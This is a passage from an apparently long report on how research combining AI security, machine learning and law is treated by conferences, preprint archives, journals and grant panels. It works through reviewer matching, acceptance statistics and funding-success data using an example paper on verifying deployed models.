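If the team split the example paper, it would send the sealed-hardware method to USENIX Security, the statistical test to NeurIPS and the legal analysis to a law review, and would have three publications instead of one. But the statistical test and the hardware certificate both depend on the lawyer's definition of "the same model". In separate papers, each author can assume a different definition without any reviewer noticing. Published tests already use conflicting definitions.

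Dropping part of the work is simpler, and *Pay Only for Disagreement* left legal assessment out of scope. A less drastic option is to move the legal analysis to an appendix. USENIX and IEEE allow appendices, but neither requires reviewers to read them. A lawyer's analysis could then appear in a peer-reviewed paper without any reviewer having read it, and a regulator might trust it more than is warranted.

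The team could recast the paper as an attack by showing how a company can pass an audit and then swap its model. This would give the paper an adversary and the kind of result that security conferences often publish. But it would also move attention away from honest companies, whose routine updates cause much of the regulator's difficulty, and the regulator would still need a check that works.

Disclosure would also be awkward for the recast paper. IEEE expects authors who find a vulnerability to tell the makers of the affected system, or others with a stake in it, before reviewing ends. Here the system's owner may be the one cheating, so the team would have to decide whether to warn the regulator first, and a lawyer's advice would again be useful.

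### Preprint archives

Authors can usually avoid the wait for a conference by posting a preprint, and arXiv is the main archive for computer science. In October 2025 its moderators tightened their practice for computer-science position papers and reviews of existing research. Authors must now show that a journal or conference has accepted such a paper after peer review. The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject papers without that proof.

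arXiv made the change because it was receiving too many review articles. Its staff said that hundreds arrived every month and that language models had made them quick to produce, 404 Media reported. Many were little more than annotated lists of references. The archive relies on volunteer moderators and cannot check quality in depth. Reviews and position papers had never been among its official content types, but moderators used to admit good ones at their discretion, so the change was mainly in enforcement.

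Ordinary research papers are exempt, including research on the social effects of technology. The example paper could go straight to arXiv if it reported the hardware, the experiments and the legal analysis together. If the lawyer submitted the legal argument alone under computer science, it would probably count as a position paper. The lawyer would then have to wait for acceptance before posting it, which matters when the argument concerns a pending decision. Papers submitted to the NeurIPS main track on 6 May 2026 received decisions on 24 September. On that timetable, a position paper about how the European Commission should use its new powers would still have been under review when those powers took effect in August.

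A second archive, the social-science archive SocArXiv, had a similar restriction for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that moderators turned away papers about AI models, tests of those models and theories about AI's future, but still accepted some empirical social science about AI in society, case by case. The pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy, which they published in March 2026.

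Both archives allow empirical research on AI's social effects, and neither set out to discourage cross-field work. The rule affects arguments and overviews, which are common forms for policy research and for early work on a problem that several fields share. Authors can post these papers elsewhere. Law scholars already use SSRN, and Stanford Libraries offer the university's authors a repository that gives each preprint a permanent identifier. Papers posted there are public, but machine-learning researchers who follow new work through arXiv are less likely to see them. It is not known how many cross-field papers the rule has delayed.

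### Why organisers keep the scope narrow

*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* separates reviewers' judgement of whether the evidence supports a paper's claims from their judgement of whether the finding is new and important. The first can take a great deal of work, and the second depends on a research community's shared sense of which problems matter. A reviewer from outside that community may be unable to make either judgement.

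The ICLR organisers point out that people who cannot assess the research themselves, including policymakers, also use peer review as a sign that a paper is credible. Suppose the example paper misreads the EU AI Act, but three cryptographers accept it because its hardware method is sound. An official who sees the conference's name might rely on the legal analysis as well as the method. By excluding legal analysis, the organisers avoid approving claims that nobody checked.

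The threat-model rule has a similar justification. A defence that works against random errors may fail at once against someone who studies it, so papers about accidents and papers about attackers need different tests. Reviewers who specialise in attackers could easily miss a mistake in a study of ordinary model failures. Desk rejection also leaves authors more time to try another venue than rejection after months of review.

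These are good reasons for a conference to refuse work its reviewers cannot assess, but weaker reasons for every conference to recruit the same kinds of reviewer. Organisers can also use a wider range of reviewers, though they then have to find those people and match them to the right papers.

### Venues made for mixed work

FAccT asks authors to choose one or more of six focus areas, which include law and policy as well as system development and deployment, and uses their choices to find reviewers with suitable expertise. Its topics include threat models, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), regulation and liability. The example paper could be submitted under both law and deployment and would have 14 pages for the whole argument.

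FAccT excludes work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing, and work on "purely hypothetical concerns". The example paper's concern isn't hypothetical, because the Commission can already inspect models. FAccT covers security and policy well, but it might reject a paper on verifying a treaty that no country has signed, or some alignment research on systems that don't exist yet.

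The call for the October 2026 meeting of AIES, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, lists alignment and the oversight of AI systems among its topics, along with governance, safety and security. The conference's programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan wrote their paper on investigating incidents for AIES.

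Both conferences publish proceedings and let authors publish only an abstract in them. The abstract-only option exists for scholars whose fields reward journal articles, since many journals refuse work that has already appeared in full. AIES also lets authors who choose this option have a version under review at a journal at the same time. A lawyer could present the example paper there and still publish it in a law review. However, the computer scientists on the team may want the full paper in the proceedings, and the team has to choose one option. FAccT reports that most of its authors have chosen full publication.

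FAccT and AIES are well established, so research on AI and society generally has places to publish. But few of the ethics-conference papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied engaged closely with AI safety, which suggests that a conference's broad scope is not enough to produce cross-field papers.

SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, is closer to the technical fields. For its fourth meeting, held in Munich in March 2026, IEEE invited work on attacks, defences, privacy, fairness, verification and the safe use of machine learning in practice. The listed topics don't include law or policy, but the conference also accepts position papers. An early call circulated by the University of Washington's ECE department (UW ECE, 2022) accepted position papers of at least five pages and research papers of up to 12, and IEEE still invited position papers for 2026. SaTML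 publishes proceedings, and three of Zhang's 16 surveys appeared there. The conference would suit the example paper's hardware and statistical test better than its legal analysis.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) runs the newest of these conferences. Its first meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a talk abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second drew more than 800 researchers and other experts from 65 countries, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*. AAAI Press published its proceedings in July 2026.

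Those proceedings contain 58 items, including studies of model safeguards, legal protection under the EU AI Act, data centres outside the United States and an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, as well as Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between safety and ethics. Judging by the titles that IASEAI lists, many of the papers belong mainly to one field. A conference can bring together engineers and lawyers who have not written anything with each other.

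Workshops at the large machine-learning conferences are a smaller and quicker way to present work. ICML hosted one on technical AI governance in July 2025. Such workshops usually accept short papers and unfinished work, and most leave the papers out of formal proceedings so that authors can publish a full version later. ICLR describes its workshops as one-day events for people who share an interest and want to form a community. A team could use a workshop to find a lawyer to work with or to learn what security specialists think of its threat model. The paper would earn less credit than one in the main conference, and arXiv's moderators may not accept a workshop's light review as sufficient for a position paper.

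Organisers are still adding venues. ACM is preparing a 2027 conference called TRUST that aims to connect machine learning, cybersecurity and policy, among other subjects. It has six main symposia and thirty smaller tracks. If each track has its own reviewers, researchers whose paper crosses fields could have to choose between tracks, as they now choose between conferences.

### Two older cases in security

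Computer security has incorporated work from other fields before. Economists and computer scientists attended the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, at Berkeley in 2002. Its founders noticed that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't pay for the losses. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, gave the example of cash machines. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a withdrawal, while British banks could more easily blame the customer and so had less reason to prevent fraud.

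The Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security began in 2005 at Carnegie Mellon University and combined security with the study of how people use computers. One of the field's best-known early results had already appeared at USENIX Security in 1999. Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email using software that was considered easy to use, and most failed. The encryption worked, so cryptographers alone would not have found the problem.

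The economics of security and usable security are now both part of mainstream security research. IEEE lists "Economics of security and privacy" and "User studies for security and privacy" among the topics of its main security symposium, and USENIX lists "Usable security and privacy". A researcher can therefore develop an idea among specialists and publish later work at a conference that the whole field knows.

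The economics workshop has mostly posted its papers online, which leaves economists free to send them to journals, while the usability symposium publishes proceedings, as computer scientists expect. Both meetings have lasted, so their survival probably did not depend on formal proceedings. Regular meetings helped by giving each subject a group of people who could review one another's work, and companies and regulators had practical uses for the results.

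Shared methods probably mattered at least as much. A security engineer can understand a study in which most users fail a task, and can check an economic claim against data on fraud. This is an interpretation of two successes, and a proper comparison would need to include workshops that tried the same thing and disappeared. Each case also joined only two fields. In the example paper, engineers and machine-learning researchers can both test whether a method catches a swapped model, but they have no comparable way to check the lawyer's definition of "the same model".

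## How reviewers judge work outside their field

Once a paper passes the scope check, its acceptance depends on a few reviewers. The organisers of a small workshop can choose them by hand, but a conference as large as NeurIPS has to rely on software. Its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to the forum user root (2025) in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*. Software that looks for reviewers with similar publications is less likely to find a good match when a paper combines fields whose researchers rarely write together.

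### How conferences match papers to reviewers

Large conferences recruit many of their reviewers from their own authors, so the reviewer pool has roughly the same mix of expertise as the submissions. A machine-learning conference that receives few papers from lawyers therefore has few lawyers to review them.

Many of these conferences use a platform called OpenReview. It gives each reviewer an affinity score for each paper, based on the reviewer's publications, and then searches for the best overall assignment that keeps every reviewer's load within a limit. NeurIPS has worked this way since at least 2021, according to the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research. Conferences often also let reviewers bid by looking through titles and abstracts and marking the papers they would like to review or avoid. The software then adjusts the scores. A paper that looks partly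 unfamiliar to every reviewer may attract few bids.

A simplified calculation shows why a paper that spans several fields tends to match poorly with reviewers. Suppose the software describes each paper, and each reviewer's past work, with three numbers for the shares that concern security, machine learning and law, and measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two descriptions. A security specialist scores 1 on a pure security paper. If the example paper about checking deployed models divides equally among the three subjects, the same specialist scores 1/√3, or 0.58, on it. Someone who has published equally in two of the subjects scores 0.82, but such people are scarce. Real systems use hundreds of numbers derived from the text, so their scores don't follow this pattern exactly.

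Software that looks for the best overall assignment can also take a good reviewer away from a paper. Suppose reviewer A has published on hardware security and a little on regulation, while reviewer B works in a distant branch of security. A's match scores are 0.9 for an ordinary hardware paper and 0.7 for the example paper, while B's are 0.6 and 0.5. If each can take one paper, giving the example paper to A produces a total of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and giving it to B produces 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Software that maximises the total therefore gives the example paper to B. Organisers can instead set the software to make the worst match as good as possible. It would then give the example paper to A and the hardware paper to B, who is a weaker match for it than A.

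Neither method ensures that the reviewers together cover the whole paper. If most of the example paper's text concerns hardware, the three people with the highest scores may all be hardware specialists, in which case nobody will check the legal part. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, can correct this, but only by noticing the gap and finding a lawyer who has time.

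The editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) found that reviewers may lack the right expertise even within a single branch of machine learning. They write that when a conference assigns all reviewers at once, the assignments depend on availability, "not necessarily expertise", and area chairs may have no say in whom they work with. The journal used to review all its papers in one annual batch, but in October 2026 it began accepting them all year. It now aims to decide on each paper within eight weeks, and an editor who knows the subject has two of those weeks to find reviewers. The editors warn that they may miss the target when many papers arrive together. The two weeks would be especially useful for a cross-field paper, because its best reviewers may never have submitted anything to the venue.

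### How outside reviewers could change a decision

Suppose three reviewers vote independently on a paper and favour it with probabilities a, b and c. A majority favours the paper with probability ab + ac + bc − 2abc, and all three do so with probability abc. The probabilities in this table are invented. An "informed" reviewer knows the paper's main subject and an "outsider" doesn't.

| Reviewers | Majority in favour | All three in favour |
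|---|---|---|
| Three informed, each 0.6 | 65% | 22% |
| One informed at 0.6, two outsiders at 0.4 | 45% | 10% |
| One informed at 0.6, two outsiders at 0.5 | 55% | 15% |
| One informed at 0.6, two outsiders at 0.7 | 74% | 29% |

If each outsider has a 0.4 chance of recommending acceptance, the paper's chance of acceptance falls by nearly a third under majority voting and by more than half if every reviewer must agree. Conferences don't count votes this mechanically, but at a selective one a single strongly negative review can get a paper rejected, which brings the process closer to requiring unanimity.

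Most of the effect comes from assuming that outsiders are harder to please. They may be, if they can't see why the problem matters or if they expect the kinds of evidence their own field uses. But they can also be more generous, because they miss faults a specialist would catch. The last row shows that case, in which the paper benefits from being poorly matched to its reviewers.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another and that their votes count equally. In practice, they read each other's reports, and many conferences ask them to rate their own confidence. If both outsiders deferred to the informed reviewer, the paper's chance of acceptance would be 60% under either rule. A short discussion could therefore remove most of the penalty if at least one reviewer understands the paper and the others know that they don't.

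### Disagreement about ordinary papers

Review is unpredictable even when a paper belongs to one field. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 23% of these papers. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rates, they would have disagreed on more than a third. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An experiment in 2014, when the conference was much smaller, produced similar results.

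A team whose cross-field paper is rejected therefore has little reason to blame the combination of fields. The noise also makes a real penalty hard to measure. Suppose ordinary papers have a 25% chance of acceptance and cross-field papers have 20%. By the standard formula, a study would need about 1,100 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Probably no conference has received that many papers combining alignment, security and policy.

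Noise in reviewing does more harm to authors who have few places to submit. If an ordinary machine-learning paper has a 25% chance at each of three conferences, and the decisions are independent, it has a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of getting into at least one. A cross-field paper that suits only one of the three has a 25% chance, even if its reviewers are fair. If it suited all three but reviewer bias lowered its chance at each to 20%, it would have a 49% chance of getting into at least one. In this example, a shortage of suitable venues hurts authors more than moderate reviewer bias does.

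### Evidence from physical-science journals

The most informative data on rejected papers come from outside AI safety. *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy) covers 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals between 2018 and 2022. Most earlier studies could examine only published papers, so they could show little about what reviewers rejected.

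Xiang and colleagues measured two things that people often treat as one. Topic interdisciplinarity is the mix of subjects in a manuscript's title and abstract. Knowledge-base interdisciplinarity is the mix of subjects among the works it cites. They scored both with the integration index, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually has the form

I = 1 − Σ s_ij p_i p_j,

where p_i is the share of subject i, s_ij is the similarity of subjects i and j, and the sum covers every pair, including each subject with itself. For example, a reference list divided equally between two subjects with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.45. If the similarity is 0.8, the list scores only 0.10. A paper on optics and lasers therefore counts as much less interdisciplinary than one on optics and law.

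The team then estimated how each score relates to acceptance among manuscripts that were similar in other respects, such as journal, year, number of authors, and the authors' earlier publications and citations. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between manuscripts) in the mix of references was associated with a 0.9 percentage-point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the mix of topics was associated with a 1.2-point lower chance. The decrease was smaller for papers that also drew on a wide range of references.

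Xiang and colleagues found that results differed greatly by type of journal. Both kinds of mixing went with better outcomes in journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary or multisubject, but with worse outcomes in journals devoted to one discipline. The average advantage of wide references across the whole collection therefore did not extend to specialist journals.

In *Study*, a University of Michigan announcement, Hindi (2025) writes that the topic penalty disappears when a paper has diverse references or is submitted to an interdisciplinary journal. In the published paper's abstract, which Hindi reproduces, the penalty only diminishes. Teplitskiy suggests in the announcement that a paper on several topics has to satisfy several audiences, while diverse references let authors combine knowledge that doesn't overlap. The data fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

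Reviewers may cause only part of the penalty. The same rise in topic mixing lowered the chance of a positive review by 0.4 points, a third of the fall in acceptance. In the majority vote described earlier, lowering each reviewer's probability by 0.4 points lowers the paper's chance by at most 0.6 points. Editors may cause some of the rest, since they can reject a manuscript before review and decide how much weight to give each report. This is a rough inference, because journals don't take majority votes.

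Based on these results, cross-field safety papers would face a small penalty at specialist venues and possibly have an advantage at mixed ones. Suppose the example paper is two standard deviations above average on both measures. At the average rates, it would lose 2.4 points for its topics and gain 1.8 for its references, a net loss of 0.6 points, compared with 20 points in the invented vote above.

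The penalty may be larger in AI safety than in physics. The physics journals' editors choose reviewers for each manuscript individually, and most combinations of physical sciences share mathematics and experimental methods, whereas law and machine learning share neither. The study is also observational. Authors choose where to submit, and those who expected a hostile reception at a specialist journal may have sent their papers elsewhere, which would make the penalty look smaller than it is. It would be rash to conclude that a team can improve its chances just by taking the law out of its abstract, which would also make the paper harder for lawyers to find.

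### The NeurIPS position paper track

In 2025 NeurIPS opened its first track for position papers, the usual form for a legal or policy argument at a machine-learning conference. The track received nearly 700 submissions. NeurIPS (2025) reported that 496 remained after withdrawals and desk rejections, and that the organisers accepted 40 of these, or 8%. The main track's acceptance rate was 24.5%.

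The low acceptance rate was mostly deliberate. The organisers wanted to help each accepted author reach a wide audience, so they took few papers and acknowledged rejecting many with high scores. The rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers disliked position papers. But one reason the organisers gave for rejecting excellent work was that some of it required "specialized expertise that might limit broader engagement". A paper that needs a lawyer and a cryptographer to assess it could be rejected for that reason, even if reviewers scored it highly.

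Papers with unfamiliar arguments faced a similar risk before review. NeurIPS said its desk rejections included papers whose argument the chairs had trouble understanding, along with papers that had formatting errors or a title that didn't match the argument. People screened every paper, sometimes three to a paper, and checked all the rejected ones a second time. These checks protect authors against carelessness, but they offer less protection if everyone screening a paper works outside its authors' field.

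About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, according to NeurIPS (2026). If each paper had three reviewers and each dropped out independently at that rate, only 27% of papers (0.65³) would have received all three reports without a replacement. The organisers had to find many emergency reviewers. It is hard to insist on expertise at that stage, because they mainly need someone who can read the paper within days. Decisions came late, and some authors missed deadlines at other conferences.

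Authors also had little chance to correct a reviewer's misunderstanding. Instead of the usual written reply to reviewers, they filled in a survey that the chairs read, and they could ask for a ruling on misconduct. NeurIPS defended the change by citing research that replies can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. The change probably hurt cross-field authors more than others, because a reviewer from another field is more likely to misread a term or miss why a step matters, and a two-sentence reply can often correct such mistakes.

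Many people in the community thought the track was biased against technical subjects. The organisers attributed some of this to submissions that belonged in the main track, such as papers arguing that everyone should adopt the authors' own method. They also conceded that the results might reflect "a reviewing pool skewed towards certain kinds of expertise". Organisers of major conferences rarely acknowledge that their choice of reviewers may have affected which subjects they accepted. But the suspected bias was against technical papers, so it doesn't support the idea that machine-learning reviewers kept policy papers out.

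For 2026 the organisers recruited reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks and restored discussion between authors and reviewers. Reviewers who are late with reviews for the position track can now have the reviews of their own papers withheld, even in another track. The shared pool should bring in more technical expertise, but it may also reduce the share of reviewers who know law or social science unless the organisers recruit them separately.

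In another change that could directly help cross-field papers, the 2026 NeurIPS call lets authors state which disciplines or methods their paper uses. NeurIPS uses the answers to allocate reviewers and to monitor the mix of submissions. It welcomes methods from other disciplines "without restriction", but warns authors not to assume that readers know their subject. A lawyer therefore has to fit both the background and the argument into nine pages. If NeurIPS published acceptance rates by declared discipline, they would be some of the first direct evidence of how machine-learning reviewers treat work from other fields.

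The track received 969 submissions in 2026, and many appeared to break its rule that people must substantially write the final paper. The organisers used a detector called Pangram, which divides a paper into passages and reports the share it classes as AI-generated. They desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and said another 123 would face rejection unless their authors showed how they had written them (NeurIPS, 2026). That left at most 791 papers for full review. The chairs argued that submitting AI-written text shifts the work of checking it to reviewers, who are already in short supply.

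This policy could affect scholars who write in another language and translate with AI, a use the chairs class as borderline but permissible. When they tested the detector on ten passages for each use, it flagged none of the translated ones. Ten passages are too few to show that it reliably clears translated text, since a detector that flagged one translated passage in five would still have about an 11% chance of flagging none. However, a paper was at risk only if most of its passages scored high, so an occasional false alarm would not have been enough for rejection.

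### The ICML position paper track

ICML has a similar track, which published the papers on safe harbours and flaw reports by Longpre and colleagues. Its 2026 rules suit policy work somewhat better. ICML's suggested topics include the regulation of machine learning, such as licensing, disclosure and monitoring after deployment. It tells reviewers to judge whether a position deserves more attention in the machine-learning community, even if they disagree with it. It also asks authors to identify who should take which steps, as policy researchers routinely do.

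ICML requires authors in its main track to help review, but exempts those who submit position papers. A team of lawyers can therefore submit a position paper without supplying a qualified machine-learning reviewer. However, the people excused are often the ones who could review other legal papers. An organiser who wants to make submission easy for outsiders and still have reviewers from varied fields has to invite such people individually.

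The position paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS would not accept the whole example paper. ICML sends technical research without a real position to its main track, and NeurIPS may reject a position paper that clearly meets another track's criteria. But the lawyer's argument about when a changed model counts as a new one would fit either position paper track.

### Paid and volunteer reviewers at the Alignment Journal

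In March 2026 a group of researchers announced the Alignment Journal. They argue that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated, and that a journal can recruit more easily from neighbouring disciplines because it doesn't have to review everything at once. The journal planned to announce submissions publicly and let any researcher nominate themselves or someone else as a reviewer, with editors checking each candidate's expertise. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but an editor will typically invite at most one of the people they suggest.

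Open nomination could find people whom matching software overlooks. A lawyer who has spent years advising on product recalls might have no machine-learning publications, and so no useful affinity score, but could see the example paper on a public list and volunteer. The method also attracts people with strong feelings about a paper, including friends and rivals of its authors, so the quality of the reviews depends heavily on how well editors check volunteers.

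The founders also proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One published version of the scheme pays $100 plus $20 per page, doubles that sum for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, earns $100 + $400 + $100 = $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early, earns $1,000 + $200 = $1,200, or $1,500 if the reviewer also writes a public summary.

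Paying reviewers may matter more for cross-field papers than for others. A machine-learning researcher who reviews for a machine-learning conference gains some standing among colleagues, and often has to review to be allowed to submit. A lawyer has neither incentive, so money may be the only reward the journal can offer. But some of the most useful reviewers can't accept it. The founders note that most employees of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would be barred from taking payment. They plan to let these reviewers direct the money to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

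The public summary, which the founders call a reviewer abstract, appears with every accepted paper. It describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. Authors may withdraw the paper if they can't agree with the reviewers and editors on the summary's wording. For a cross-field paper, the summary could also record which parts the reviewers were competent to check. An official reading the example paper would then know if nobody had examined the legal analysis.

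The founders tested paid reviews and reviewer-written abstracts on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent and $100 for the abstract, or about $850 per paper in total. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond after the conference. The founders had expected arguments over the abstracts but saw very few. The trial had no comparison group of unpaid reviewers, and conference deadlines may explain the prompt reports. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet sent the payments or asked participants what they thought.

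MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal had opened to all authors in October 2026. Its website that month showed four papers under review, all mainly about the theory of AI systems and how to control them. One had two of the three reviewers it needed, another had one of two, and the other two had none. Those numbers come from the first weeks and may be due more to the journal's newness than to its method.

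The Alignment Journal's scope excludes most of the work that would test whether its system helps across fields. The journal says it is currently unlikely to review papers on governance or security engineering, though it may consider them later. It desk-rejects benchmarks, as well as attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. It does invite interdisciplinary work that connects alignment with economics-style mechanism design, moral philosophy or statistical physics. The founders say their editors' expertise influences which topics the journal covers. All four papers under review are on topics an alignment theorist would recognise.

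The journal would almost certainly reject the example paper as a whole, but one part might qualify if it were rewritten as theory. The journal's standard is that a claim should still matter if a particular model or dataset vanished, and a proof that no test based on prompts alone can catch a certain kind of dishonest provider would meet it. The hardware prototype and the reading of California's statute would have to be submitted elsewhere.

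### AI as an additional reviewer

AI systems may be able to supply some of the expertise that a panel lacks. In a trial for its 2026 conference, AAAI, a large AI association, added one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, to each of 22,977 submissions. The trial cost less than $1 per paper. The Alignment Journal reports that survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and that one of the largest advantages was in finding technical errors.

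AI review is attractive for cross-field papers because the same system can check a cryptographic argument, a statistical test and a quotation from a statute. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new and important, which human outsiders also find difficult. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The trial covered AI papers in general, so it doesn't show whether an AI review would make a security specialist fairer to a paper that is half about law.

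The Alignment Journal is using language models for the narrower task of suggesting human reviewers to its editors. A model can detect when two fields use different words for the same problem, which a search based on keywords or co-authors may miss. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the editor can ignore it. The editor still has to persuade the person to review, and in a survey that the journal cites, 75% of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept.

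## How grant categories and review panels treat cross-field proposals

A cross-field team often needs money before it has anything to publish. The example paper's team would have to rent special hardware, pay for thousands of prompts and cover several months of a lawyer's salary to check that a deployed model is the one that passed its tests. A company could pay for this itself, but a university team would probably apply for a grant. Most research on how funders treat cross-field applications covers science in general, and the main studies don't report on AI safety separately.

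### From application to ranking

The team first chooses a funding category, which may be a standing programme for one discipline or a special call on a theme. The funder's staff check that the proposal fits the category and send it to reviewers, who score it. In many systems a panel of researchers then meets to discuss the scores and rank the proposals, and the funder pays for them in that order until the money runs out. A good proposal can fail because others in the same category scored slightly higher.

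The grant category an applicant chooses determines which proposals theirs competes against. In *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, Seeber gives the example of a proposal that combines physics and chemistry. The applicant has to send it to either the physics or the chemistry panel, where it competes with proposals whose goals and methods belong entirely to that panel's discipline.

A proposal can also go unfunded because it spans two programmes. Suppose a funder has one programme for AI security and another for AI policy. The security programme would pay only for the sealed hardware and the attempts to cheat it, and the policy programme only for the lawyer. Each manager might like the project but reasonably believe the other should fund it.

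The team could split the proposal, but this is riskier than splitting a paper. If each half has a 20% chance and the decisions are independent, the team has a 4% chance of getting both grants, 32% of getting only one and 64% of getting neither. A half-funded project may be worth little, because the test depends on the lawyer's definition of "the same model". A single proposal with a 15% chance would be much better, if some programme would accept it.

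### Lower success rates in Australia

The best-known figures come from *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), which analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, including the rejected ones. The programme funded fundamental research in every academic field through one annual competition, so applicants whose projects combined the sciences and humanities didn't have to choose between separate schemes.

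Applicants described each proposal with one or more of 1,238 field codes and gave each code a percentage. The codes form a tree. "Phylogeny and Comparative Analysis", for example, belongs to Evolutionary Biology, which belongs to Biological Sciences. Bromham and her colleagues work in a biology department, and they borrowed a measure that ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different conservation areas. For a proposal with n codes, where n is at least 2, its usual form is

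D = (1 − Σ c_ij p_i p_j) / (1 − 1/n),

where the top half is the integration index that Xiang and colleagues used for physics manuscripts, p_i is the share of code i, and the similarity c_ij is how much of the tree codes i and j have in common. Dividing by 1 − 1/n makes the highest possible score 1.

A proposal with a single code scores 0. An equal split between two unrelated codes scores 1, and a 90:10 split between the same codes scores 0.36. An equal split between two codes that share half of the tree scores 0.5. The score therefore increases with both the balance and the distance between codes, so adding a token art component to a biology project raises it only a little.

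The higher the score, the lower the chance of funding. On the line that Bromham and colleagues fitted, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403D)).

This gives a success rate of 20.5% for a proposal with one code, 17.4% for an interdisciplinarity score of 0.5 and 14.7% for a score of 1. The most interdisciplinary proposals were 5.8 percentage points (28% in relative terms) less likely to succeed than the least interdisciplinary ones.

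Suppose the example proposal is split equally among security, machine learning and law, that the two computing fields share a third of the tree, and that law shares nothing with either. The proposal would score 0.89, which corresponds to a success rate of 15.3%. Without the legal work, it would score 0.67, which corresponds to 16.5%. On these assumptions, dropping the legal work would raise the team's success rate by only about one percentage point.

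In the Australian data, proposals from nearly all fields had lower success rates when they mixed in other fields. Averaging the fields' success rates doesn't explain this, because fields with low rates would then have gained from mixing. The penalty remained when Bromham and colleagues controlled for the applicants' institution. Team size doesn't explain it either, since proposals with more chief investigators did slightly better. Proposals that contained words such as "interdisciplinary" also had lower success rates.

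Mixed proposals may have been weaker on average, as Bromham and colleagues acknowledge. Partners from distant fields need time to build a working relationship and agree on what their words mean, and they may write the application before they have done so. They also have to explain more fields within the same page limit. A fair panel would then give them lower scores. Mixed proposals may instead have been stronger on average, because a team that expects prejudice may apply only with its best idea. The true penalty would then be larger than 5.8 points. The data contain no measure of a proposal's quality apart from the decision, so there is no way to separate bias from weakness with them.

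A funder should change the reviewers if they are biased, but help teams prepare if the proposals are weak. The Research Council of Norway's *Interdisciplinary research* (2019) suggests small planning grants for new projects. In the example team, giving the lawyer and the engineer a few thousand pounds to settle their definitions might do more good than a kinder panel.

### What happens in panels

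Kristin Oxley, an adviser at the Research Council of Norway, watched panels to find out how the disadvantage arises. In *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) concludes that individual reviewers assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and tend to prefer work that resembles their own. Panel discussion can then preserve or strengthen these tendencies. According to the slides for her 2026 talk, *Hvordan jobber fageksperter med vurdering av søknader* ("How experts assess applications"), her data came from 81 panels in nine calls by Norwegian, Nordic and European funders, and from 94 interviews with panel members.

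Before the panel meets, reviewers judge how good the proposal is in their own discipline and give little credit for what combining fields might achieve. One reviewer for NordForsk, a funder of joint Nordic research, hesitated to give top marks to a project because half of it was in an unfamiliar field. "So you put it in between, and this results in an average score," the reviewer told Oxley.

Such caution can lead a panel to reject a proposal in which no reviewer has found a fault. Suppose a security specialist, a machine-learning researcher and a lawyer each think their own third of the example proposal deserves 6 out of 7. If each gives the other two thirds a cautious 4 and reports the average, all three report 4.7, and the proposal would rank below a single-field proposal that all three rated 5. If each had scored only the part they understood, the example proposal would have received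 a 6, but nobody would have scored whether the three parts fit together.

Discussion could solve the problem by letting panellists pool what they know, and in some of Oxley's panels it did. She quotes one panellist who realised during discussion that a score of 4 rested on a mistake and offered to raise it to 6. But even when reviewers told colleagues to disregard their mark because the subject was outside their area, one interviewee said, the easiest thing was still to average all the marks. A panel may also start from the first scores it hears and adjust them too little, or end up with a more extreme view than its members held before they met, a tendency psychologists call group polarisation.

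Oxley describes a Norwegian social science panel that discussed an interdisciplinary proposal on COVID. Its scores ranged from 4 to 6. One member had given it all 4s, mainly because plenty of other money was available for COVID research and it seemed unreasonable for social scientists to pay for this project. Another had given it 6s but then agreed that it read like a science project presented as social science, and that the scores should reflect this. This second panellist asked why the proposal hadn't gone to a science panel, though a science panel might have asked why it hadn't gone to a social science one.

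Time pressure makes panels worse at judging cross-field proposals. At a NordForsk meeting, one panellist who wanted to speed up offered to lower a proposal's interdisciplinarity score from 6 to 4 because the proposal had been hard to understand. The others agreed, and the panel also capped its overall score at 4. The proposal may have been badly written, but the panel spent very little time checking whether it was.

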